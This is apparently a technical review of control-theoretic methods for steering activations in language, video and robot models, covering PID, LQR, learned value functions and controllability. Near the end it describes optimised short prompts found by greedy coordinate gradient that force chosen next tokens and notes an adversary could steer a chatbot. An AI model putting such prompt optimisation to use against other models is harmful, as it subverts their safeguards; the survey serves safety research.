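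The measurement captures only the part of the error that lies along the direction of the initial error. If the initial error is (1, 0) and the error at a later layer is (0, 5), the inner product is zero even though the error has grown fivefold. The random network has enough layers for the curves to settle, but it has learned nothing about toxicity or refusal, so it tests only the equation.

A trained model often has only a few dozen layers, but that can be enough for the error to settle. In the example, proportional control with K = 0.4 halves the error's distance from its plateau at every layer, so the error is close to its final value after five or six layers. The integral controller needs about fifteen.

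The larger difficulty is that the theory's steady state requires the layers to become alike, but trained layers have different weights. If the disturbance in the example rises by 0.01 per layer, the integral term lags behind it and leaves a constant error of 0.1. The proof includes such changes as a second disturbance, which the integral term can't remove.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a model has a finite number of layers and that nobody knows at which layer the error settles. They therefore prefer gains that reduce the error quickly, with a derivative term to limit overshoot. On Gemma-2-9B, adding a small derivative term raised the success rate on a jailbreaking test from 76.6 to 78.5 per cent.

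### Is the running system closed-loop?

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad et al.), which uses a linear quadratic regulator, raises the more basic objection that PID Steering is open-loop when it runs. PID Steering computes its error offline, as a mean over training texts, so every u(k) is already fixed when a user's prompt arrives.

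The definition of PID Steering supports them, since no term in it depends on the user's activation. In terms of the heating example, an engineer uses feedback from a hundred test houses to adjust a timer until their average temperature is right, then installs the same timer, without a thermostat, in every new house.

Individual texts can have large errors even when the average error is zero. Suppose two texts have errors of 2 and 0. A controller with K_p = 1 shifts both by the average error of 1, which leaves errors of 1 and −1. The average is now zero, which satisfies the theorem, but the first text is still short of the target and the second, which needed no correction, has moved past it. If the next layer multiplies errors by 1.1, both errors grow, and the controller does nothing because their average is still zero.

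Nguyen and colleagues' abstract describes a closed-loop design, which is accurate only for the computation of the vectors. Computing them layer by layer, as in Mean-AcT, is real feedback. The vectors are then fixed, so applying them takes almost no compute, and new texts that resemble the training texts should have a similar average error. But the theorems don't guarantee anything about an individual prompt, and an unusual or adversarial prompt is the kind of disturbance for which a user would want feedback.

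### Feedback at every token

The controller in *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) does take measurements during the run. It works across tokens instead of layers, and controls when to steer instead of how strongly. At the 16th layer, it either adds a fixed vector αv to the activation or leaves the activation unchanged. A *budget* sets the share of tokens it may steer. The direction v comes from the ten sparse-autoencoder features that best separate texts with the behaviour from neutral ones.

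The controller is called CLABS, for Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering. For each token it measures how far the activation extends in the desired direction and expresses this alignment, ŝ, in standard deviations from its mean on calibration texts. It then computes

error: e(t) = s* − ŝ(t)

recent average error: ē(t) = (1 − β)ē(t−1) + βe(t)

steering probability: p(t) = p₀ + κ_p e(t) + κ_i ē(t), limited to the range from 0 to 1

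and steers the token with probability p(t). The setpoint s* is 0.75, and the gains are κ_p = 1.0, κ_i = 0.2 and β = 0.2. The constant p₀ is adjusted to meet the budget.

The average ē is a *leaky* integral, so old errors gradually fade from it. With these gains it covers roughly the last five tokens. Through this term, a persistent error raises the steering probability by up to 0.2 times the error's size, while an error of the same size that changes sign at every token raises or lowers it by only 0.02 times that size. The controller therefore uses more of its budget on a sustained drift than on a brief lapse.

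CLABS measures and changes the activation at the same point in the same layer. A correction affects only the layers after that point, both in its own pass and, through attention, in the passes for later tokens. The next measurement comes before those layers, so the correction can influence it only by changing which tokens the model generates. The feedback therefore passes through the text, even though the sensor is a direction in activation space.

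#### The gain region

The stability proof assumes a linear response:

ŝ(t+1) = φŝ(t) + (1 − φ)b + g·m(t) + noise

Here φ is the share of the alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the alignment the text would settle at without steering, and m(t) is 1 if the controller steers token t and 0 otherwise. Steering one token therefore raises the next token's alignment by g. With a = φ − gκ_p, the average error converges if

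0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκ_i < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β

For β = 0.2, the right-hand limit is at least 9, so the integral gain is unlikely to cause trouble. The first condition is stricter. With κ_p = 1.0, it requires g ≤ φ. Eshraghi and colleagues give no estimates of φ or g for their models, so they have not shown that the gains they used lie inside the region. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a controller outside the region may still be stable.

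The proof also assumes that p(t) never reaches 0 or 1. At κ_p = 1.0, a change of one standard deviation in alignment moves the probability across its entire range. If alignments during steering follow a normal distribution with the same spread as in calibration, and the small integral term is ignored, at most about 38 per cent of tokens have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For the others, the controller acts as a simple switch, which the linear analysis doesn't describe.

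Because the integral is leaky, it reduces the steady-state error without removing it. For example, when φ = 0.6, g = 0.4, b = 0 and p₀ = 0.2, the average error settles at 0.275 with κ_i = 0 and at 0.25 with κ_i = 0.2. In the second case, the controller steers half of the tokens.

But this comparison holds p₀ fixed, while the experiments adjust p₀ to hold the budget fixed. In the linear model, any method that steers half of the tokens reaches the same average alignment, whichever tokens it picks. Eshraghi and colleagues recognise this and attribute the benefit of good timing to differences in how tokens respond, which their linear model leaves out. The proof therefore concerns stability and can't explain why the method works well.

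#### Effects on behaviour and fluency

The paper tests Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on reducing toxicity and on inducing fear or sadness, using separate classifiers to score the text. The comparison includes choosing tokens at random, rules based on the model's uncertainty, and Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), the paper's own simpler method, which steers the least aligned tokens and has no memory.

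CLABS and CFP changed behaviour more than the other methods at equal budgets, for both models and all three targets. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random choice or the uncertainty rules. On the emotion targets, CLABS steered about half the tokens and achieved about 90 per cent of the effect of steering all of them.

The gain in fluency was also large. For Gemma 2 2B, they applied the toxicity-reduction vector to answers to 200 ordinary instructions, and a language model judged each steered answer against the unsteered one:

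| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from measuring the current token. In a test that removed parts of the controller, again at a budget of one half, steering with a constant probability reduced toxicity by 0.12. The integral term alone reduced it by 0.15, the proportional term alone by 0.21, and both together by 0.24. Adding the integral term to the proportional term therefore gained 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02 over three runs, so the evidence that memory helps is weaker than the evidence that feedback helps.

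Steered text can stay fluent but become less helpful. When CLABS steered half of the tokens toward fear, perplexity rose only to 25.4, but the same judge preferred the steered answer in 44.6 per cent of cases.

### Measuring the error from a robot's behaviour

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A controller can measure the outcome directly, without a probe, because the height and speed of a robot arm are physical quantities. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) use this to steer OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

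Each neuron in the model's feedforward layers adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. The researchers select ten neurons whose vectors favour words such as "up", "left" and "forward", and replace their multipliers with a common value α. Earlier work kept α constant. Here a PID controller sets it at every time step:

α(t) = 4.0·e(t) + 0.5·(sum of errors so far) + 1.0·(e(t) − e(t−1)), limited to the range from 0 to 20

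The error is the target height or speed minus the measured value. The height target is twice the arm's initial height, and the speed target is 30 centimetres per second. Both targets exceed anything the unsteered arm reached.

These are averages over four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark:

| Steering | Tasks completed, height target | Tasks completed, speed target | Mean speed with speed target (cm/s) |
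|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 71.4% | 14.24 |
| Constant α = 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% | 12.31 |
| PID | 71.0% | 72.5% | 14.26 |

Babu and colleagues emphasise that PID control preserves task success, whereas strong constant steering destroys it. But it hardly changed the behaviour it was meant to steer. Mean speed stayed less than half the target, and mean height stayed within 4 millimetres of the unsteered value on every set of tasks. They consider mean speed a poor measure because the arm stands still while it grasps objects. Their alternative, the largest excess over 20 centimetres per second, didn't rise either, averaging 3.01 without steering and 3.00 with PID control across the four sets.

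The controller did better on pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2. A measure of how high and how long the arm stayed above a threshold rose from 39.2 to 47.3, close to the 48.0 reached with constant steering. The model completed 46 per cent of the tasks with PID control, compared with 40 per cent without steering and 12.5 per cent with constant steering. Mean speed rose from 16.9 to 18.9 centimetres per second, still far below the target.

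Integral action should remove a persistent error, but an arm that always stays at twice its starting height can't pick up a mug from a table. The target is meant to make the arm move higher when the task allows it, and a PID controller has no information about when that is. Babu and colleagues therefore also trained a controller for each task by reinforcement learning, rewarding both the desired motion and completion of the task. It completed 73.9 per cent of the LIBERO tasks under height steering and 76.1 per cent under speed steering, though its mean speed was no higher than the unsteered model's. The training started from the PID controller, and when they started it from random settings instead, task success fell from 75 to 65 per cent.

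## Planning ahead across layers and tokens: linear quadratic regulators and value functions

PID steering and LiSeCo both respond to errors that have already appeared, without predicting what later layers will do to a correction. A *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) makes this prediction using a linear approximation of the dynamics that LiSeCo leaves out, and plans the corrections across layers together. In 2026, researchers applied LQR to language models, video generators and robot models. In a language model, the plan covers only one forward pass. Methods that look ahead across tokens need to predict how the text will turn out, and they learn to do this from examples.

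### How the next layer changes a correction

A correction added at layer 10 passes through layer 11, which can amplify it, shrink it or change its direction. If the correction is a small vector d, the output of layer 11 changes by about Ad, where A is the layer's *Jacobian*, the matrix of rates at which each output component changes with each input component. For example, if A has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), a correction of (0.1, 0) becomes (0.1, 0.2), which is more than twice as long and lies mostly along the second component.

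An early correction is therefore useful if later layers amplify errors, as in the doubling example for LiSeCo, but mostly wasted if they would shrink the errors anyway.

### The cost, the recursion and the feedback law

Let d_k be the activation's deviation from its target at layer k. LQR assumes linear dynamics:

d_(k+1) = A_k d_k + B_k u_k

The matrix B_k describes how the input enters. It is the identity if the controller adds u_k directly to the layer's output. The controller then minimises

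J = d_TᵀQ_T d_T + Σ_k (d_kᵀQ_k d_k + u_kᵀR_k u_k), with k from 1 to T − 1

The designer chooses the weights Q and R. If Q_k is a number q times the identity, the term d_kᵀQ_k d_k equals q|d_k|². Raising Q penalises deviations more heavily, and raising R does the same for corrections.

The solution starts at the last layer with S_T = Q_T and works backward:

Γ_k = (B_kᵀS_(k+1)B_k + R_k)⁻¹

K_k = Γ_k B_kᵀS_(k+1)A_k

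S_k = Q_k + A_kᵀ(S_(k+1) − S_(k+1)B_kΓ_kB_kᵀS_(k+1))A_k

The third line is the *Riccati recursion*. The number dᵀS_k d is the lowest cost that any controller can achieve from layer k to the end, starting from a deviation d. A function that gives the best achievable future cost from each state is called a *value function*. The best input is

u_k = −K_k d_k

The gains K_k depend on the matrices but not on d_k, so they can be computed before any prompt arrives. The controller is still closed-loop, because it multiplies the gains by the deviation it measures during the run.

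### A two-layer example

Suppose the deviation is a single number that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.2 at each of two layers. The cost is the square of the final deviation plus the squares of the two inputs. The recursion gives S_3 = 1, S_2 = 1.44 × 1/2 = 0.72 and S_1 = 1.44 × 0.72/1.72 ≈ 0.60. S_1 is the total cost of the best plan.

| Controller | First input | Second input | Final deviation | Cost |
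|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 2.07 |
| One correction at the end | 0 | −0.72 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| Plans one layer ahead | −0.60 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| LQR | −0.50 | −0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Waiting until the end to steer gives a cost about 70 per cent higher than the best plan's. A controller that looks only one layer ahead gives a cost within 3 per cent of the best plan's, so most of the gain here comes from acting early.

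Full planning matters more if the layers shrink the deviation. If each layer halves it, LQR makes a first correction of only 0.06, and the total cost is 0.028. The controller that looks one layer ahead makes a first correction of 0.25, and its total cost is 0.070, because it doesn't account for the second layer, which would halve the deviation without any correction.

LQR leaves some deviation in both cases because, under the chosen weights, removing the rest would increase the penalty on inputs by more than it would reduce the penalty on deviation. With growth of 1.2, raising the weight on the final deviation to 100 reduces that deviation from 0.42 to 0.006 but roughly doubles the sum of squared inputs, from 0.43 to 0.84.

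### Activation-LQR

Skifstad, Yang and Chou apply this to language models in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. Their method, Activation-LQR, starts from the usual difference-of-means steering vector, which points toward the desired texts. At layer k, let μ_k be the length of this vector and v_k the vector rescaled to length one. The *feature strength* of an activation x_k is v_k·x_k, and its setpoint is

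β*_k = λμ_k

The user chooses one number λ for all layers. Multiplying λ by μ_k adapts the target to each layer, since activations differ in size across layers.

The shortest change that gives x_k the target strength is (β*_k − v_k·x_k)v_k, by the same geometry as in LiSeCo. Activation-LQR treats the opposite of this vector as the deviation d_k. The feedback law then becomes

u_k = (β*_k − v_k·x_k) K_k v_k

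and the controller adds u_k to the output of layer k at the last token position. The vector K_k v_k usually points in a different direction from v_k. With the Jacobian from the first example, v = (1, 0) and unit weights at the last step, Kv is (0.5, 1). The layer turns a deviation along the first component mostly into the second component, so the correction has to act there.

The Jacobians should come from the activations of the current prompt, but computing them for every token would be far too slow. Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, at the mean activations of the desired texts, and reuse the gains for every prompt and token. Generation on Llama-3-8B still slows from 47 to 34 tokens per second. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the stored gain matrices take up 2.0 gigabytes, compared with 9.6 for the model itself. As long as v_k stays the same, K_k v_k is a fixed vector, and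 storing only these vectors would take about half a megabyte. At run time, Activation-LQR is therefore ordinary activation steering with a planned direction at each layer and a strength that depends on the current activation.

The controller pushes activations toward the setpoint from both sides. If the goal is low toxicity and an activation is already past the setpoint, the controller pushes it back toward the toxic side, whereas LiSeCo with a one-sided limit would leave it unchanged. The setpoint formula also measures feature strength from the origin of activation space. Suppose undesired texts average 10 along v and desired texts average 12. Then μ is 2, and λ = 1 sets the target at 2, which is far below both averages, on the undesired side. The researchers tune λ by experiment, which can correct such an offset only to the extent that the offset is proportional to μ at every layer.

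### The bound on the tracking error

Theorem 4.2 limits how far the activation can stray from a reference path. The path consists of the mean desired activations x̄_k, and the deviation in the theorem is d_k = x_k − x̄_k. The bound is

|d_k| ≤ |Φ_(k,1)| |d_1| + Σ_i |Φ_(k,i+1)| (|ε_i| + (L_i/2)|d_i|²), with i from 1 to k − 1

It contains four quantities:

- |d_1| is the deviation at the start, before the controller has acted.
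- Φ_(k,j) is the product of the matrices A − K from layer j to layer k − 1. Its size |Φ_(k,j)| is the largest factor by which these layers and the controller together can stretch a deviation.
- ε_i is the mismatch in the reference path, x̄_(i+1) − layer(x̄_i). The mean of a layer's outputs usually differs from its output at the mean. If a layer squares its input and two texts have activations of 1 and 3, the mean output is 5, but the output at the mean is 4, so ε is 1.
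- L_i measures the curvature of the layer. The error of the linear prediction is at most (L_i/2)|d_i|².

Whether the bound is useful depends on the curvature term. Suppose |A − K| = 0.6, |ε| = 0.05 and L = 0.5 at every layer, with one-component activations. From a starting deviation of 1, the bound falls to 0.90 and then 0.79, and eventually settles near 0.14. From a starting deviation of 2, it grows to 2.25, 2.67 and 3.43 over the first three layers. The threshold is a starting deviation of about 1.46, below which the controller removes error faster than the curvature can add it. Above the threshold, the theorem still holds but guarantees very little, because the bound keeps growing with each layer.

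#### The controller in the theorem

The theorem describes a controller that reacts to the whole deviation, u = −K(x − x̄), but Activation-LQR reacts only to the part along v, so the matrix in the product should be A − Kvvᵀ instead of A − K. Suppose every layer multiplies deviations by 1.2 and K is 0.6 times the identity. The theorem's controller then shrinks deviations in every direction, while Activation-LQR shrinks only the part along v and the rest grows about sixfold over ten layers. If the layers mix directions, some of that growth ends up along v.

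Corollary 4.3 applies the bound to the error in feature strength, |v_k·x_k − β*_k|. Its proof assumes that the reference path has the target strength at every layer (v_k·x̄_k = β*_k). The mean desired activations don't generally satisfy this condition. In the example with averages of 10 and 12, satisfying it would require λ = 6, and the required value could differ between layers. Without the assumption, the bound needs an extra term, |v_k·x̄_k − β*_k|, for the distance between the reference path and the setpoint.

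Changing the matrices and adding the extra term can fix both problems. Even then, the result would limit the distance from a setpoint without enforcing a hard constraint. A designer who needed a feature strength of at least 2 and had a valid error bound of 0.3 could place the setpoint at 2.3, but the cost function itself does not rule out any activation.

### How linear the layers are

Activation-LQR requires each layer to be nearly linear around a given activation and to have a similar Jacobian at the activations that different prompts produce. Because the Jacobians are similar, the method can use one set of gains for every prompt.

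To test it, Skifstad and colleagues took 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. Their score measures the overlap between the output directions that each Jacobian amplifies most, weighted by the amount of amplification, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect alignment. For unrelated prompts, it reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts that were all about clouds, the middle layers scored around 0.5. All these values were well above the baseline for random matrices. Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern. Jacobians from computer code also partly aligned with those from Japanese text and from adversarial prompts.

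The score compares only the outputs, so it doesn't measure whether two Jacobians map the same input to the same output. A matrix A and its negative, −A, get a perfect score of 1, even though a gain designed for one would make errors grow in the other. The evidence suggests that a layer writes to similar directions for different prompts, but the controller also needs the layer to map the same input to similar outputs across those prompts.

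The second test is closer to what the controller does. The researchers used LQR to track a reference path from a randomly chosen prompt and compared the deviation with the bound of Theorem 4.2. They set each L_i to the largest curvature seen in a sample of runs. In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed within the bound at every layer, and results were similar on two other models. When the model had to track a path for computer code from a Japanese prompt, or started from an adversarial prompt, the bound became looser but tracking remained stable. The researchers plot the deviations relative to the typical size of activations but give no summary number.

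This test used the theorem's controller, which reacts to the whole deviation. It also can't certify the bound for new prompts, because a new prompt may lead to a region more strongly curved than any in the sample, where the true deviation may exceed the estimated bound. The experiments on text provide better support for the method, with Activation-LQR reducing toxicity more than the other steering methods on most of the models tested.

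Skifstad and colleagues also plan only within a single forward pass. They leave later tokens out of the optimisation and apply the same controller again in each new pass. They suggest treating the random choice of a token as a disturbance, but neither they nor Tran and colleagues, in BarrierSteer, bound how far one token can move the activation.

### Video generators: planning in 64 dimensions

A text-to-video diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in several denoising steps, each of which is a pass through all the layers. It processes all frames at once, so its activations are very large. In Wan 2.1-14B, the activation for a 41-frame clip has 11 × 30 × 52 × 5,120 components, or about 88 million. The Jacobian for a single layer would have as many rows and columns, and would take up more than 30 petabytes. At the same precision, the Jacobian for a language model with 4,096-component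 activations takes up 67 megabytes.

Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, therefore plan in a much smaller space. They run the model on pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, record the differences between activations, and extract 64 directions that account for most of those differences. If P projects an activation onto these directions, the reduced Jacobian is PAPᵀ, with a different P on each side of A. Standard software can compute this 64 × 64 matrix by pushing 64 test vectors through the layer, without forming A. In the main experiments, the controller adds the same vector to the embedding of every token in the text prompt.

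This plan extends further than the one for language models because it runs through the layers of every denoising step, covering the whole generation of a video up to the final decoder.

The reduction loses information, and the paper's bound includes the loss. If the 64 directions capture a share ρ of the feature's mean difference, the feature strength of the full activation is

β_full = √ρ · β_reduced + η

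where η is the part that lies outside the 64 directions. With ρ = 0.81, an error of 0.2 in the reduced space contributes 0.18 to the full error. The controller can't see η, so any deviation of η from its expected value adds to the error in full. A further term bounds the effect of everything outside the 64 directions on the motion inside them. The researchers say that their guarantee holds only while this effect stays within the assumed bound, and they recommend combining the method with filters on prompts or outputs.

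Jacobians from 20 prompts differed from each other much less than random matrices do. This comparison was a check on whether Jacobians could be reused, and it measured the size of their difference to avoid the problem with signs.

The controller then reduced the share of videos with prohibited content, as judged by GPT-4o:

| | Unsteered | Best of three other methods | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1-14B, average over five categories | 36.9% | 26.1% | 14.6% |
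| HunyuanVideo-1.5, average over five categories | 31.5% | 28.6% | 12.2% |

The gains varied by category. On HunyuanVideo-1.5, violations fell from 43.8 per cent to zero in the sexual category but only from 32 to 24 per cent in the terrorism category, where a method that edits the model's weights reached 16 per cent.

LQR also changed the videos more than the other methods did. On a similarity score computed from descriptions of the original and steered videos, it averaged 0.61 on Wan, against 0.67 to 0.83 for the others. For gore it scored 0.41. Hong, Chan and colleagues attribute this to the removal of harmful content, which necessarily changes the description. This is plausible, but the score doesn't distinguish necessary changes from unnecessary ones. The three other methods also differ from LQR in ways besides not planning ahead, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement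 comes from planning.

### World action models: where planning helped and where it didn't

A world action model controls a robot by predicting future camera images together with the robot's next movements. Such models often fail if someone moves the camera, starts the gripper in an unusual position or adds noise to the image. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) steer the model's activations back toward those of undisturbed runs.

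They again plan in a reduced space, but make a separate plan for each denoising step. They also raise the penalty on inputs over successive groups of movements, so the steering is strongest at the start of a task and then fades.

Before steering, they tested whether a flat boundary could separate the activations of normal and disturbed runs after projection onto three dimensions. It could in Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, but hardly at all in LingBot-VA. They then compared LQR with a version of Activation Addition on groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO-10. The table shows the average share of tasks completed:

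| Model and disturbance | Unsteered | Activation Addition | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera moved | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper moved | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera moved | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
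| LingBot-VA, gripper moved | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Activation Addition produced the largest gain, 41 percentage points for image noise on Cosmos-Policy. The researchers suspect that the feature is so clearly separated there that a constant push is enough. LQR did better in the other cases, but the averages have standard errors of about 4 or 5 points, so some of the differences between the two methods may be due to chance.

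On LingBot-VA, neither method helped much, as the separation test had predicted, but feedback limited the harm. Activation Addition lowered performance by up to 21 points, while LQR stayed within 3 points of the unsteered model.

The paper's test of linearity is more direct than the one for language models. It compares the reduced activation the linear model predicts after a random push with the one the layer produces, and finds a cosine similarity close to 1. This similarity can overstate the model's accuracy, because both vectors include the activation the layer would have produced without the push. If that shared part is (10, 0), the push actually adds (0, 1) and the model predicts (0, −1), the cosine similarity is still 0.98. Comparing only the changes would be a stricter test.

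### Learned value functions over tokens

Planning across tokens also requires a value function, but a Riccati recursion cannot compute it because the model samples each token and no linear equation describes how the activations for one token lead to those for the next. Researchers therefore train a network to estimate the value from examples.

An early method of this type was RE-Control, which Kong, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (2024). A reward model, which is a network trained to score answers, rates finished texts. RE-Control trains a small network V to predict that final score from the activation at each token:

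V(h_t) = expected value of V(h_(t+1)), with V equal to the reward at the end

Representation editing with a value model V changes each activation during generation by a few gradient steps that increase V. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes this as a two-step process, first training the value model and then perturbing activations token by token. Unlike Activation-LQR, the approach looks ahead to the end of the answer, but as Skifstad and colleagues point out, it needs compute-intensive training on large datasets and an optimisation at test time.

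Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, learn whether a text will become unsafe at any point. Their method, BRT-Align, takes its name from the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which a system will enter a forbidden region at some later time. In the standard formulation, a margin ℓ(h) is negative inside the forbidden region, and the value is the lowest margin still to come:

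V(h_t) = min(ℓ(h_t), V(h_(t+1)))

The tube consists of the states where V is negative. If the margins over three tokens are 2, −1 and 3, the value at the first token is −1, which indicates in advance that the second token is unsafe. A prediction of the final score alone could miss the unsafe token, since the text ends well. BRT-Align uses the tube to monitor and steer generation, and intervenes only when the activation approaches an unsafe region.

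#### What learning does to the guarantee

For a physical system with known equations and few dimensions, an engineer can compute the tube numerically on a grid. Any state outside the tube is provably safe, up to the accuracy of the computation. This method is infeasible for an activation with 4,096 components, because even two grid points per component would require 2^4096 points.

Random sampling creates a more basic difficulty, because a language model gives almost every token a nonzero probability. If the value had to cover every possible continuation, almost every activation would be inside the tube, since some unlikely sequence of tokens would lead to an unsafe text. A value learned from sampled texts avoids this problem but covers only the kinds of continuation in the sample. It only estimates risk, so a positive value no longer proves that the text will stay safe.

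Steering can make estimation errors worse. Suppose two nearby activations have true values of −1 and 0.5, but the network estimates them at 1 and 0.5. A controller that increases the estimate moves toward the first activation, which is unsafe. A safety margin, like the one for an approximate classifier in the continuous-time model, would help only if someone could bound the network's error.

Later work confirms that the result depends on how the value function is trained. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and reports consistently better results than RE-Control. It also lists three limitations: the steering depends on carefully tuned step sizes and step counts, the fixed reward models and labels restrict which attributes the value function can represent, and the experiments cover only single-turn prompts.

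A learned value function is easier to rely on for monitoring than for steering. Karnik and Bansal suggest that their monitor could stop generation or refer the case to a person. The network may still miss an unsafe continuation, but a monitor that only stops generation never pushes an activation into a region where the network has no training data.

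## Measuring whether a target can be reached at all

Most of the proofs so far assume that some permitted input can bring the system to its target. Control engineers usually check this before they design a controller. Two theoretical papers raised the question for language models in 2023, and in 2026 the GenCtrl toolkit offered a way to answer it by sampling, with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee covers the model's output rather than its activations, and it holds only for the kinds of input the researcher samples.

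### Reachable sets and controllability

The *reachable set* of a starting state contains every state or output that some permitted input can produce from it. A system is *controllable* on a set of targets if it can reach all of them from every starting state.

The house in the PID example loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than outside. Suppose its boiler supplies at most 1.5 kilowatts. When it is 0 °C outside, the boiler can't keep the house warmer than 15 °C. If the setpoint is 20 °C, an integral controller turns the boiler up to its maximum and leaves it there, and the house stays 5 degrees too cold. The proof that integral action removes a constant error doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the boiler can supply the necessary 2 kilowatts.

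Reaching a state and reaching an output are separate problems. A heating system may be able to set the average temperature of two rooms (the output) but not the temperature of each room (the state). Conversely, a controller that can reach every state still can't produce an output that no state yields.

### Early theory: controllability of a chatbot

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user can steer a chatbot into any state by choosing prompts. The state is the sequence of tokens in the model's context window. Under the textbook definition, the answer is trivially yes, because random sampling gives almost every sequence a tiny chance of appearing. They therefore call a model controllable only if some input leads to the target almost certainly. They also restrict the targets to "meaningful" sentences, which they define as sentences one could assemble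 from pieces of text found on the internet.

They prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for controlling the most recent tokens. The necessary condition is that, whatever the most recent tokens are, the model can produce every possible next token by some choice of the earlier context. The sufficient condition is much stronger: with the rest of the context fixed, each choice of one particular earlier token must lead to a different next token, and together these choices must cover all possible next tokens.

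The sufficient condition is implausible for actual tokens. A model that continues "Hello, 2 + 2 =" with "4" will probably do the same if the greeting is "Hi", so two different greetings lead to the same token. Soatto and colleagues postulate a one-to-one relation only between meanings, where a meaning is a class of equivalent sentences, but they do not prove that trained models satisfy it. They rely on this postulate to conclude that an adversary could steer a chatbot to any meaning, and that a designer could use the same controllability to keep it away from toxic ones.

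### A bound for one attention layer

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) object in *What's the Magic Word?* that these results are hard to use because they are restricted to meaningful sentences. Soatto and colleagues say they can't predict the reachable set for gibberish, which optimised prompts often resemble. Bhargava and colleagues allow any sequence of tokens as a prompt, place it before a given text and ask which next tokens the prompt can make the model produce.

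Their theorem covers a single self-attention layer. The layer's output for each token is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. Let r_i be the part of the output for token i, computed without a prompt, that is perpendicular to the desired output. A prompt has to cancel this part. The theorem shows that no prompt of k tokens can reach the desired output if, for any token i of the given text,

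|r_i| > kγ_i, with γ_i = e^α σ_v M_u / g_i

Here g_i is the total unnormalised attention weight that token i gives to the text itself. The factor e^α limits the weight one prompt token can receive, and σ_v M_u limits the size of the vector it contributes. The exponent α grows with the lengths of the token vectors and with the largest factors by which the layer's query and key matrices can stretch them.

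Suppose |r_i| = 0.6, σ_v M_u = 1, e^α = 2 and g_i = 20. Then γ_i is 0.1, so no prompt of five tokens or fewer can reach the target. The theorem does not determine whether a longer prompt can, because it only identifies unreachable targets. If α is 10 instead, e^α is about 22,000 and γ_i is about 1,100, so the theorem does not rule out even a one-token prompt. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose when a few directions are stretched much more than the rest. They leave out the feedforward part of the layer and call analyzing multiple layers an open problem.

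### How far ten tokens can move the next one

Their experiments instead study the reachable set by searching for prompts that work. For each text from Wikipedia and each target token, they looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the target the model's most probable next token. For prompts of up to three tokens, they built the prompt backward one token at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. For longer prompts, they used greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to propose token swaps. Other researchers had used it to find jailbreaks.

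| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the text | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Any token in the vocabulary, drawn uniformly | 46.4% | – | – |

The true next token is an easy target, since training teaches a model to give it a high probability. More surprisingly, the last row shows that prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes turned one of the least probable tokens into the most probable. Among the tokens the search reached, the required prompt length hardly depended on the token's initial probability.

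These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt can reach the target. They also cover only a single output token, from a model that always picks the most probable one. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs and conversations to later work.

Nosrati and colleagues describe later work on models built from state-space equations. Researchers can analyse these models' internal states for controllability and for *observability*, which is whether one can infer the state from the outputs. Another later method, BRT-Align, learns which activations lead to unsafe text and uses this to steer the model.

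### GenCtrl: estimating reachable sets from samples

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat the whole model as a black box. They argue that work on steering, prompting and fine-tuning takes controllability for granted, and that earlier theory often relies on impractical assumptions. Two of the researchers also worked on LiSeCo, and several worked on Mean-AcT.

GenCtrl describes a dialogue that starts from an initial text. The user sends an input, the model answers, and the exchange may continue for several turns. A fixed *readout* turns each answer into a measurement, such as the answer's length in characters or its formality score from a classifier. The researcher chooses the readout and the probability distributions from which GenCtrl draws initial texts and inputs.

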